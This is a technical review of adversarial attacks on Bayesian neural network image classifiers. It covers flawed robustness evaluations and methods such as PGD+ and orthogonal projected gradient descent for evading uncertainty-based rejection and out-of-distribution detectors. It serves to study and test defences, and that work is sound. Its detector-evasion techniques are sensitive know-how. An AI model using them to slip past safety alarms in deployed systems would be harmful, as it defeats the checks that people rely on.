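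This barely hinders an attack on uncertainty. Suppose that, at a distance $t$ from the manifold, one weight sample gives the correct class a probability of $0.8 + t$ and another gives it $0.8 - t$. The average stays at 0.8, so the label doesn't change, but model uncertainty rises from zero on the manifold to 0.008 nats at $t = 0.05$ and 0.032 nats at $t = 0.1$. Its slope is zero only on the manifold, and PGD often begins from a random point within the budget, which would nearly always be off the manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues themselves note that the average gradient off the manifold vanishes but its variance generally doesn't, so the samples still disagree there.

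The theorem does not protect out-of-distribution inputs, which start away from the manifold. In the example, an attacker at $t = 0.1$ who wants low uncertainty can follow the slope back towards $t = 0$. Uncertainty can also have a gradient along the manifold, since it is higher for ambiguous digits than for clear ones.

### The original experiments

Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 images per dataset with a budget of 0.1, using 250 posterior samples to estimate each gradient. The table compares their MNIST results with those of Feng and colleagues.

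| Method | Test | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Carbone and colleagues, budget 0.1, 15 steps | about 95% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| HMC | Feng and colleagues, budget 0.3, 40 steps | 95.9% | 11.6% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | Carbone and colleagues, budget 0.1, 15 steps | about 95% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Variational inference | Feng and colleagues, budget 0.3, 40 steps | 97.4% | 51.5% | 0.07% |

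Carbone and colleagues also tried random noise, moving each pixel up or down by the full budget, and this reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 85.0%. Across two datasets and two inference methods, noise lowered accuracy more than PGD did in three of the four cases. They took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished as predicted, but a faulty attack would produce the same pattern.

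### Averaging in the wrong order

The original attack computed a loss for each weight sample and averaged the gradients, instead of averaging the probabilities first and computing a single loss.

Suppose two weight samples give the true class probabilities of $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$. The second sample is already fooled, so the attacker should work on the first. The gradients of the two objectives are

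$$\text{average loss:}\;\; -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\nabla p_1}{0.99} + \frac{\nabla p_2}{0.01}\right) \qquad\quad \text{loss of the average:}\;\; -\frac{\nabla p_1 + \nabla p_2}{0.99 + 0.01}$$

The formula on the left gives the fooled sample 99 times as much weight as the other, while the one on the right weights them equally. An attack on the average loss can therefore look successful while barely changing the average prediction. If it lowers the fooled sample's probability for the true class from 0.01 to 0.0001, the average loss doubles from 2.31 to 4.61, but the average probability of the true class falls only from 0.500 to 0.495.

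The theorem is about the average of the samples' separate gradients. In the limit, averaging before or after taking the gradient gives the same result, because all samples assign the same probabilities on the manifold and so get equal weight. In a real network the samples disagree, so the order matters, and the weaker attack is the one that uses the average in the theorem.

Some researchers still attack the posterior samples one by one. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares priors on a breast cancer dataset by applying FGSM to each of 100 samples and combining the results. This measures how easily the individual networks fail, which may be quite different from how easily their average fails.

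### Applying softmax twice

Ordinary classifiers usually output raw scores, and standard attack software applies softmax to them inside the loss. A BNN has to convert scores to probabilities before averaging, so its output has already been through softmax. If the software applies it again, a ten-class prediction that is completely certain becomes

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 9e^0} = \frac{2.718}{11.718} \approx 0.23$$

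for the predicted class and about 0.085 for each of the others. The loss is then 1.46 when the network is certain of the right answer and 2.46 when it is certain of a wrong one. With a single softmax, it would run from zero to infinity. Feng and colleagues found this error in the code of every earlier study they re-examined, including that of Smith and Gal.

The networks' raw scores were also so large that the gradients came out as exactly zero for many inputs. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack left those pixels unchanged. Feng and colleagues scaled the scores down by a factor of 100 while building the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, had run into the same problem with networks based on those of Carbone and colleagues. They avoided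 it by computing the loss from the raw scores.

Gradients that round to zero are easy to mistake for gradients that cancel. Carbone and colleagues did show examples in which single networks had clearly nonzero gradients and the average gradient shrank as they added samples. But averaging shortens vectors that point in even partly different directions, and an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient's components is unaffected by its length.

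### What remains of the claim

The fall from 97.0% to 2.19% overstates the effect of the coding errors, because Feng and colleagues also tripled the budget from 0.1 to 0.3 and took more steps. They do not report a corrected figure for the same networks at 0.1. At 0.3, the standard budget, ordinary undefended networks fail completely.

They trained their own networks and tested them at a range of perturbation budgets. At small budgets, robust accuracy varied considerably with the random seed and training settings, and BNNs had no marked advantage over ordinary networks. At a budget of 0.3, small convolutional networks trained with four Bayesian methods, including HMC, kept between 0.5% and 0.7% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, so it is unclear whether larger ones would do better.

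Bortolussi and colleagues report lower accuracy under attack in a revised version of their paper. With a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, PGD reduced accuracy from 91.4% to 86.4% for HMC, from 97.4% to 50.8% for variational inference, and from 98.4% to 33.4% for an ordinary network. These networks had a single hidden layer, so the results don't directly correct the earlier ones. The attack still averages the separate gradients. A stronger attack could only lower the figures, and it might lower them more for the BNNs, since an ordinary network has nothing to average. I would treat 86.4% as an upper limit on the HMC network's robustness.

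The group does not appear to have published a reply. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* appeared in its final form in a journal in 2025, a year after the re-evaluation, but the revised manuscript does not cite Feng and colleagues.

Feng and colleagues also retested a defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, a training penalty meant to make BNNs more robust. The original test computed its gradient from one randomly drawn network instead of the average. Its PGD step was also tens of thousands of times larger than the budget, so each step moved pixels from one edge of the allowed range to the other. With these flaws and the double softmax fixed, accuracy under PGD fell from 11.4% to 4.2% at a budget of 0.16, and from 3.6% to 0.04% at 0.3.

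### Cheaper attacks and attacks without gradients

Attacking a BNN properly takes more computation than attacking an ordinary network, because each step needs several weight samples. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, explain that the attacker computes the gradient with one set of samples and the network classifies the image with another. Using more samples for the gradient strengthens the attack by reducing this mismatch, but can't remove it completely. The number of samples the defender uses for the prediction does not affect robustness.

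Däubener and colleagues found a shortcut for attacking networks trained with variational inference. They set every weight to its posterior mean and attacked the resulting single network. On MNIST, FGSM on this network was about as effective as FGSM with five posterior samples, and took 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. The shortcut worked less well with PGD, which overfitted to the single network.

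An attacker can also search for adversarial examples without the BNN's gradients. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2020) does this with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with random perturbations within the budget, keeps those that cause higher loss, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, it was up to 40% more effective than PGD against HMC networks. Wicker and Laurenti also helped prove the theorem, so members of the same group had shown by the end of 2020 that their PGD attack was missing adversarial examples.

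Yuan and colleagues attribute PGD's poor results to the vanishing gradient, but their PGD took only five steps, so a weak attack could also be responsible. They also trained an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions and attacked the imitation with gradients. Against HMC, this worked considerably better than attacking the BNN itself, which suggests that useful attack directions existed.

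A gradient-free attack can still have this problem. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes, so it can fail where the output is flat. It did about as well as PGD against the HMC networks of Yuan and colleagues. Bortolussi and colleagues found BNNs more robust than ordinary networks under ZOO, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than the same result under the genetic algorithm would be.

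### Rules for testing a BNN

Feng and colleagues drew seven recommendations from these failures, mainly with accuracy in mind. Some need changes when an attacker targets the uncertainty estimates.

| Recommendation | When the target is uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Attack the loss of the averaged prediction | Adapt: attack the exact measure that the system uses |
| Apply softmax only once | Unchanged |
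| Fix normalisation layers, but keep dropout and other randomness on | Unchanged |
| Check that gradients don't vanish during the attack | Adapt: some zero gradients are legitimate |
| Increase the budget until the model fails; if it doesn't, attack fixed weight samples | Adapt the second half: one sample has no model uncertainty |
| If PGD fails, try AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks | Adapt: replace its label-based objectives |
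| Design the attack for the whole prediction pipeline | Unchanged |

The order of averaging also matters for uncertainty, since averaging the samples' entropies gives the data uncertainty instead of the total. With two classes, if one sample gives a class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average entropy is only 0.056 nats, but the total is at its maximum of 0.693. An over-confidence attack that minimised the average entropy could stop there even though the system would reject the image.

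A second softmax would do even more harm in an attack on uncertainty than in an attack on labels, because a completely certain ten-class prediction would appear to have an entropy of 2.23 nats, barely below the maximum of 2.30.

The gradient of entropy is zero when all classes are equally probable. An under-confidence attack that reaches this point has finished, but an over-confidence attack that starts there is stuck, and the tester should restart it from a random nearby point. If the gradient is zero because the raw scores are too large, the remedy is the same as for attacks on accuracy.

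Raising the budget is a useful check on an attack, whether it targets accuracy or uncertainty. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, and no uncertainty measure can separate right answers from wrong ones. If a test at that budget shows otherwise, the attack is at fault.

A single weight sample can't replace the BNN when the attack targets model uncertainty, but it can provide a starting point, much as the strongest attack on Smith and Gal's detector began with dropout off. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* follows the advice to attack the whole pipeline, using a version of PGD+ with 25 steps on the label and 25 on the uncertainty. Testers should try both raising and lowering a network's uncertainty, because it may be easy to lower even if it is hard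 to raise.

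## Attacks that change the label and lower the uncertainty together

To get past an uncertainty alarm, an attacker needs a wrong label and low uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on dropout achieved both without an uncertainty term in its objective. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made both requirements explicit. They were looking for what they called high-confidence, low-uncertainty (HCLU) adversarial examples, which solve

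$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max f^*(x+\delta) > 0.95, \qquad \mathrm{var}\, f^*(x+\delta) \le \mathrm{var}\, f^*(x)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $f^*$ is the classifier's prediction. The attacker wants the smallest perturbation that gives the wrong class more than 95% confidence and keeps the uncertainty no higher than it was for the original input.

With two classes, the entropy of a prediction made with 95% confidence is below 0.199 nats, so an attack that met only the confidence condition would get past many alarms that use total uncertainty. The variance condition matters because the classifier in this study also outputs a separate uncertainty, which can be high even when the prediction is confident.

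### Why they attacked a Gaussian process

That classifier was a Gaussian process, the model that a BNN turns into when its layers are infinitely wide. Before a final conversion to probabilities, its prediction for a new input has a mean and a variance with explicit formulas:

$$\text{mean} = k_*^{\top} K^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k_{**} - k_*^{\top} K^{-1} k_*$$

The vector $k_*$ holds the similarity of the new input to each training input, $K$ holds the similarities among the training inputs, $k_{**}$ is the new input's similarity to itself, and $y$ holds the training labels. The mean determines the class. The variance depends only on how close the new input is to the training inputs, and the labels don't appear in it.

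If a Gaussian process has one training point, and the similarity at distance $d$ from that point is $e^{-d^2/2}$, the variance at that distance is $1 - e^{-d^2}$. This is 0 at the training point, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The variance rises smoothly, without the holes that Smith and Gal found in dropout's uncertainty. A Gaussian process also averages over infinitely many decision functions, whereas a BNN in practice averages over a few weight samples. Grosse and colleagues therefore considered Gaussian processes a promising defence. If an attack succeeds against one, the cause can't be holes in the uncertainty or having too few weight samples.

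Ordinary attacks did have detectable effects. For example, the variance rose with the budget of FGSM. Grosse and colleagues used such effects to build a defence that rejects any input whose confidence or variance falls outside set upper and lower limits. The defence rejected or correctly classified more than 90% of attacked inputs in most tests, although some attacks on a spam filter reduced this to about 36%. An attack that minimised the $\ell_2$ norm lowered the variance on every dataset without being designed to. Grosse and colleagues suspect this happened because the Gaussian process also measures similarity by $\ell_2$ distance.

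### What low uncertainty cost the attacker

Grosse and colleagues made HCLU examples for four two-class tasks and then gave them to a separately trained BNN.

| Task | Attack success on the Gaussian process | Average perturbation | BNN accuracy on clean inputs | BNN accuracy on HCLU examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 or 1 | 100% | 47.4 | 98.8% | about 5% |
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 93% | 23.4 | 96.6% | about 20% |
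| Malicious programs | 100% | 39.5 | 99.2% | about 5% |
| Spam emails | 100% | 0.64 | 91.6% | about 10% |

The perturbation size of 47.4 reported for the 9-or-1 task can't be an $\ell_2$ distance if pixel values run from 0 to 1, because two 784-pixel images can then be at most 28 apart. The formula printed in the paper adds up the absolute changes instead. If the reported sizes are those sums, the average pixel in this task changed by 0.06. Grosse and colleagues inspected the altered digits and found that they still looked like their original class.

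They also ran the attack without the variance condition. The average perturbation changed by no more than 1 on every task except 3-or-8. Requiring low uncertainty therefore added at most 2% or 3% to the size of the perturbation for the 9-or-1 digits and the malicious programs. The comparison is uninformative for spam because the entire perturbation averages only 0.64. Without the condition, the attack often produced examples with higher uncertainty than the originals, even though examples that would pass the alarm existed at almost the same distance.

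The BNN misclassified most of the transferred examples and was confident about many of them. Grosse and colleagues also attacked an ordinary network with Carlini and Wagner's method, set to produce a large margin in favour of the wrong class, but the BNN tended to have low confidence in its errors on those examples. An attacker who knows only that the target is some Bayesian model could therefore do better by crafting examples on a Gaussian process than on an ordinary network. However, the evidence comes from histograms of the BNN's confidence, and Grosse and colleagues don't report how many examples would pass a given rejection threshold.

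### Pursuing two goals with one search

The constrained problem is manageable for a Gaussian process because the formulas are explicit and the tasks are small. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is much harder for a deep network. An ordinary attack must produce the wrong label, which is a complicated requirement, and stay within the budget, which is a simple one. PGD follows the gradient of the loss to meet the first and uses projection to meet the second. An alarm adds another complicated requirement, and there is no simple way to project an image onto the set that the alarm accepts.

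The usual solution is to add the two goals together and minimise the sum. For total uncertainty $H$ and the average probability $\bar{p}_y$ of the correct class, the attacker could minimise

$$\ln \bar{p}_y(x') + \lambda\, H\big(\bar{p}(x')\big)$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of low uncertainty. Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. With two classes and a probability $p$ for the correct one, the slope of this objective is

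$$\frac{1}{p} - \lambda \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The attack reduces $p$ only where the slope is positive. For an image that the network classifies correctly, this requires $\lambda < 0.51$ when the probability of the correct label is 0.9, $\lambda < 0.22$ when it is 0.99, and $\lambda < 0.145$ when it is 0.999. If $\lambda$ is too large, the attack makes the network more certain of the correct label. The image then easily avoids setting off the alarm, but the network still classifies it correctly, a failure that Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. A value of $\lambda$ that works at the end of the search can be wrong at the start, and in the worst case no fixed value works throughout.

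Attacks that use a weighted sum can still succeed. In the appendix to *LiBRe*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested their own Bayesian detector on ImageNet by adding an uncertainty term to ten existing attacks. Against seven of them, the detector's AUC was between 0.04 and 0.25, far worse than guessing. It stayed above 0.96 against the other three. Two of those take a single step, like FGSM, and the third randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient. Deng and colleagues concluded that an attacker with full knowledge would probably defeat the detector. They did not report how many of the examples still had the wrong label, so some of the low scores could partly reflect perturbation waste.

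Bryniarski and colleagues avoid the weight by choosing one goal at each step. If the image doesn't yet have the label the attacker wants, the step follows the label gradient. If it does, the step follows the detector's gradient. The two often point in nearly opposite directions, in which case each step undoes the last. Their remedy is to remove from each step the part that would affect the other goal. For a label gradient $g_L$ and a detector gradient $g_D$, the label step becomes

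$$g_L - \frac{g_L \cdot g_D}{g_D \cdot g_D}\, g_D$$

This vector is at right angles to $g_D$, so a small step along it leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. The method beat four published detectors, none of which used Bayesian uncertainty. In the original evaluation of one detector, attacks had a reported success rate of 2%. With the same budget and a 5% false-alarm rate, the new attack succeeded every time.

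### PGD+

Feng and colleagues use a simpler sequence for BNNs, called PGD+. It completes all the label steps before starting on the uncertainty:

1. Run the BNN on the original image and record the class $\hat{y}$ that it predicts.
2. Take 40 PGD steps that raise the loss $-\ln \bar{p}_{\hat{y}}$. At each step, draw ten weight samples and average their predictions before computing the loss.
3. Starting from the resulting image, take 40 PGD steps that lower the entropy of the average prediction, again with ten weight samples per step.

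Both stages share one budget, because the projection always limits distance from the original image, not from the image produced by the first stage.

Because the attack uses the predicted class, the attacker doesn't need to know the correct one. The two are usually the same, since the networks in these tests classified between 92% and 99.6% of clean images correctly. But if the original prediction is wrong, the first stage moves the image away from the wrong class and might correct the error.

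The second stage does not use labels, so its effect depends on where the first stage ends. With two classes, lowering the entropy raises the probability of the more probable class. If the first stage has reduced the probability of the correct class to 0.45, the second will tend to reduce it further. If the first stage has reduced it only to 0.55, the second will tend to raise it again and restore a confident correct answer.

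Raising the entropy in the second stage can undo the error, because it pulls the image back towards the point where the classes are equally probable. The version of PGD+ in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* raises entropy in the last 25 of its 50 steps. On MNIST, 50 steps of ordinary PGD reduced an undefended BNN's accuracy from 96% to 6%, while this version reduced it only to 53%. Having half as many steps to change the label may explain part of the gap. Results for "PGD+" in the two papers are therefore not comparable, and the version that raises entropy does not test whether confident errors can avoid triggering an alarm.

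The formulations differ in what the attacker has to choose and in how they can fail.

| Formulation | The attacker chooses | The search looks for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained (HCLU) | Minimum confidence and maximum uncertainty | The smallest change that meets both conditions | Hard to solve for a deep network |
| Weighted sum | Budget and weight | The best compromise within the budget | One weight may not suit the whole search |
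| Two-stage (PGD+) | Budget and number of steps | The lowest uncertainty reachable after a label attack | The second stage can restore the correct label |

Feng and colleagues report that PGD+ was stronger than both a weighted sum and 80 steps aimed only at the label, but they give no figures for either comparison. They targeted only total uncertainty because they found no evidence that model uncertainty detected attacks better. Against Smith and Gal's detector, they used a variant called TransferPGD+, which turns dropout off in the label stage.

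PGD+ also keeps lowering the uncertainty after it is already too low to trigger an alarm with a fixed threshold. The extra steps don't help against such an alarm, and could cause the image to be rejected by a defence that also rejects unusually low uncertainty, such as the one by Grosse and colleagues. They help the attacker when a test ranks all images by uncertainty, which is how Feng and colleagues measured success.

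### The range of average selective accuracy

Their measure was average selective accuracy (ASA), computed at rejection rates from 0% to 99%. The test set is half clean and half attacked.

To see what the scores mean, suppose the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly. Accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so after it has rejected a share $r$ of the whole set, the accuracy on the rest is

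$$A_{\text{perfect}}(r) = \frac{0.5}{1-r} \quad \text{for } r \le 0.5, \text{ and } 1 \text{ afterwards}$$

The area under this curve is

$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + 0.5 = 0.5\ln 2 + 0.5 \approx 84.7\%$$

A fully inverted detector rejects all the clean images first. Its accuracy falls to zero at a rejection rate of 50% and stays there:

$$A_{\text{inverted}}(r) = \frac{0.5-r}{1-r} \quad \text{for } r \le 0.5, \text{ and } 0 \text{ afterwards}$$

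This gives an area of $0.5 - 0.5\ln 2 \approx 15.3\%$. A detector that rejects images at random has an expected accuracy of 50% throughout, so its ASA is 50%.

Feng and colleagues give the range as 12.5% to 87.5%, which treats both curves as straight lines until they level off. The curves actually bend, because the number of accepted images shrinks. With 50 clean and 50 attacked images, a perfect detector that has rejected 25 leaves 50 correct answers out of 75, or 66.7%, where a straight line would give 75%. The bend also raises the minimum above 12.5%, so a score of 17% is closer to complete failure than it appears from the published range.

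The range also depends on how many attacked images the network still classifies correctly. If it classifies a share $c$ of the whole test set correctly, random rejection gives an ASA of $c$ and a perfect detector gives $c(1 - \ln c)$. This is why some scores for weak attacks are above 84.7%. The function-space network classified 41.9% of MNIST images correctly under FGSM, so $c$ was about 0.71 and the maximum ASA was about 95%. The network scored 88.5%.

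### Results by method and dataset

The experiments used the standard budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a budget of 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They used a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, where HMC would have taken too much computation. Each prediction was an average over 100 weight samples. The table gives ASA in per cent.

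| Dataset | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Mean-field | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | Function-space | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Mean-field | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
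| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Random noise did almost no harm. When Feng and colleagues replaced the attacked half of the test set with noisy images, ASA was at least 97.9% for every method, because the networks still classified most of those images correctly.

FGSM caused many errors, but the uncertainty estimates still helped detect them. The uncertainty of the attacked images did not fall below that of the clean ones, so accuracy rose as the system rejected more images. PGD reduced accuracy on the attacked images to below 7% in all eleven cases, so the limits of 15.3% and 84.7% are close to the true ones.

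The uncertainty stage made the largest difference to function-space inference on MNIST, where it cut ASA from 38.8% to 17.5%, close to the minimum. It also cut ASA for mean-field inference on MNIST from 35.3% to 20.3%. In both cases, PGD alone had already made the alarm worse than random. The extra stage lowered the scores by three to seven points on FashionMNIST and by at most three points on CIFAR-10.

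It did not help against dropout on MNIST, where ASA rose slightly from 24.6% to 27.3%. This rise may be noise, since the reported variation was 1.2 points for PGD and 1.8 for PGD+, or the second stage may have restored some correct labels. An attacker who wants the worst result for each image should run both attacks and keep the more damaging output.

HMC on MNIST is the exception. Its ASA was 63.2% under PGD and 60.2% under PGD+, so rejecting uncertain images still helped. Feng and colleagues write that all methods fail and come "quite close" to the minimum, which isn't true of this result. It is still well below the 84.7% that a perfect detector would achieve, and the undetected errors could be serious. On FashionMNIST, HMC fell below 50% under both attacks, though it remained the most resistant method.

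One explanation is that a more accurate posterior gives uncertainty estimates that are better at detecting attacks. The weight samples from HMC may disagree in ways that make them hard to fool with one image, whereas samples from dropout or mean-field inference tend to come from one region of weight space and are easier to fool together. However, the HMC run in this experiment was quite short. Feng and colleagues discarded 100 samples and kept another 100, with 20 small steps for each, for a total of 4,000 steps. Izmailov and colleagues could need more than that for a single sample. The appendix also describes training on only 10,000 MNIST images. These choices could have affected the uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of posterior quality.

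The result also doesn't prove that HMC would withstand a stronger attack. PGD+ used ten weight samples per step, and an image that makes those ten agree may not make the hundred samples used in the prediction agree. Feng and colleagues say they found more samples unnecessary, but their main aim was to break accuracy, which PGD had already done. I would want the HMC test repeated with more samples and several random starting points before treating 60% as a measure of HMC's resistance.

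### When an attack on accuracy is enough

Ordinary PGD is not designed to evade the alarm, but it made the alarm worse than random rejection in ten of the eleven cases. On CIFAR-10, it moved the alarm's score 78% to 87% of the way from random rejection (50%) to complete inversion (15.3%). On FashionMNIST, excluding HMC, it moved the score a little over halfway.

PGD can change the label and lower the uncertainty together because it doesn't stop at the first error. With two classes, the attacker's two goals coincide once the label has flipped, and the remaining steps make the model more confident in the wrong answer. FGSM takes only one step and can't adjust its direction, so it usually leaves the uncertainty high enough to signal the error.

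With more than two classes, an attack can change the label and still leave the uncertainty high. Suppose the correct digit is a 7, half the weight samples give nearly all the probability to a 4, and the other half give it to a 9. The average probability of a 7 is then close to zero, so the label attack can barely lower it further. But the total uncertainty is about 0.69 nats, nearly all of it model uncertainty, so an alarm could catch this image. The second stage of PGD+ would push the samples to agree on the 4 or on the 9. This may be why that stage added so much against function-space inference on MNIST, although Feng and colleagues did not test that explanation.

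The errors did become more confident in that case. Feng and colleagues also measured the average negative log-likelihood of the accepted predictions, which is high when the network gives the correct class a very low probability. For function-space inference on MNIST, it rose from 7.48 under PGD to 10.34 under PGD+, but for HMC only from 4.06 to 4.45. The PGD+ figures correspond to typical probabilities for the correct class of about 0.00003 with function-space inference and 0.012 with HMC.

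Anyone testing an alarm should therefore run both attacks. Testing with FGSM alone would have made every method in the table look useful. PGD alone would have exposed most of the failures but made function-space inference on MNIST look much less vulnerable than it was. PGD+ runs for eighty steps and PGD for forty, so some of PGD+'s advantage could come from the longer search.

These results are for budgets large enough to make ordinary networks fail almost completely. With a smaller budget, PGD could not move inputs as far past the decision boundary, so more of its errors should remain uncertain. The uncertainty stage would then have more errors whose uncertainty it could lower, but a smaller budget for doing so. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy at smaller budgets and left the effect on detection to future work.

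## Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Most of the attacks so far start from an image that the network can classify. Feng and colleagues argue that tests of BNNs should also cover out-of-distribution inputs, because detecting them is a main use of BNNs. They cite benchmark studies in which BNNs did this better than the best ordinary networks. A hospital might accept the extra computation of a BNN for this ability alone, and an attack that defeated it would remove that reason even if accuracy stayed the same.

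### No correct label, but a correct reaction

When a digit classifier receives a picture of a shoe, no digit is correct, so robust accuracy is undefined. An ordinary attack on the label is also impossible, because its loss, $-\ln \bar{p}_y$, requires a correct class $y$. An attacker can therefore target only the model's uncertainty.

This makes the attack easier to judge in one respect. Nobody can say exactly how uncertain the network should be about a badly written 7, but it should be very uncertain about a shoe, and remain so after a small perturbation, because a slightly altered shoe still isn't a digit. The budget therefore has a different purpose here. It stops the attacker from replacing the shoe with a real 7, for which low uncertainty would be right.

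### Half digits, half clothing

Feng and colleagues built test sets in which half the images were familiar and half came from another dataset. They paired MNIST digits with FashionMNIST clothing, clothing with digits, and CIFAR-10 photographs with street photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They perturbed only the unfamiliar half, using FGSM or forty steps of PGD to lower the total uncertainty. They used the same networks and budgets as in their tests on adversarial examples. The table gives average selective accuracy (ASA) in per cent.

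| Familiar images | Method | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 83.9 | 83.7 | 61.0 | 47.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.9 | 83.8 | 55.2 | 20.0 |
| MNIST | Mean-field | 83.9 | 83.8 | 48.2 | 18.0 |
| MNIST | Function-space | 84.1 | 84.2 | 60.0 | 15.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 77.6 | 79.0 | 61.9 | 45.1 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 77.1 | 78.3 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| FashionMNIST | Mean-field | 75.3 | 76.7 | 46.5 | 16.8 |
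| FashionMNIST | Function-space | 76.8 | 80.0 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.5 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field | 79.2 | 78.3 | 73.0 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 80.5 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 15.2 |

If the network classifies every familiar image correctly, a perfect detector scores about 84.7% and a completely inverted one about 15.3%. Before the attack, all four methods were close to perfect on MNIST. After PGD, function-space inference was completely inverted on all three datasets, and dropout and mean-field inference scored within about six points of 15.3%. Some scores are slightly below 15.3% because the networks also misclassify some familiar images.

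On MNIST and CIFAR-10, function-space inference was the best method before the attack and the worst after it, so a good score on unperturbed images did not predict resistance. The method is designed to give high uncertainty away from the training data, and it did so on ordinary unfamiliar images. But training can encourage high uncertainty only at the inputs it samples, and an attacker can search between them for inputs where uncertainty is low. This may explain the reversal, though Feng and colleagues did not test that explanation.

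HMC was again the most robust method. Under PGD, it scored 47.2% on MNIST and 45.1% on FashionMNIST, with reported variations of 2.1 and 1.5 points. These scores are hard to distinguish from those of random rejection, which scores half the network's accuracy on familiar images, or 49.6% for HMC on MNIST and 46.2% on FashionMNIST. Feng and colleagues describe HMC's scores as worse than random rejection because they are below 50%. The attack made HMC's uncertainty useless for this task, but it made the other methods' uncertainty misleading. As in the earlier tests, a stronger attack might lower HMC's scores further.

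FGSM lowered the scores on CIFAR-10 by only two to six points, whereas PGD with the same budget inverted all three detectors. Feng and colleagues write that FGSM was too weak to reverse the selective accuracy curve. Their claim fits the CIFAR-10 results, but not those for function-space inference on FashionMNIST, where a single FGSM step reduced the score from 76.8% to 28.9%.

### Why the detector rejects the familiar images

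The familiar images were unchanged in this experiment, but a user who rejects the most uncertain half of the test set would still lose nearly all of them, because ASA depends on how the images rank by uncertainty.

Suppose five pictures of digits have entropies between 0.01 and 0.30 nats, and five pictures of shoes have entropies between 1.0 and 1.8. A system that rejects images with entropy above 0.5 classifies the digits and rejects the shoes. If an attacker lowers the entropy of every shoe picture to 0.001, the system classifies all ten images and gets the five shoes wrong.

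If the user reacts to the errors by lowering the threshold to 0.005, the system rejects all five digits and none of the shoes, so every remaining answer is wrong. The same happens if experts can check exactly half of the images and the system sends them the most uncertain ones, because they receive only the digits and the shoes go unchecked.

A shoe can end up with lower entropy than a real digit because the attacker has optimised each shoe for low entropy, and nobody has done this for the digits. Some digits are smudged or ambiguous, which raises their entropy. PGD can also keep lowering a shoe's entropy past that of a typical digit. Using model uncertainty to detect the shoes would not make them score higher than the digits again, because model uncertainty falls towards zero along with total uncertainty.

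### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, had run a similar attack on other methods. They trained models on MNIST and tested them on pictures of the letters A to J, then trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on pictures of house numbers. They attacked deep ensembles, DUQ, DUE and SNGP. DUQ measures how far the network's representation of an image lies from a typical point for each class, while DUE and SNGP put a Gaussian process on top of a neural network.

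Their attack raises the probability of whichever class the network already favours. With two classes, this is the same attack as lowering the entropy. If $p$ is the probability of the favoured class, the two gradients are

$$\nabla H = -\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla p \qquad\qquad \nabla(-\ln p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

For $p$ above 0.5, both gradients are negative multiples of $\nabla p$. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so it takes the same step with either objective. At $p = 0.5$, an entropy attack gets stuck, but the gradient on the right is still usable. This matters for unfamiliar images because a well-behaved network should give all classes about the same probability on them.

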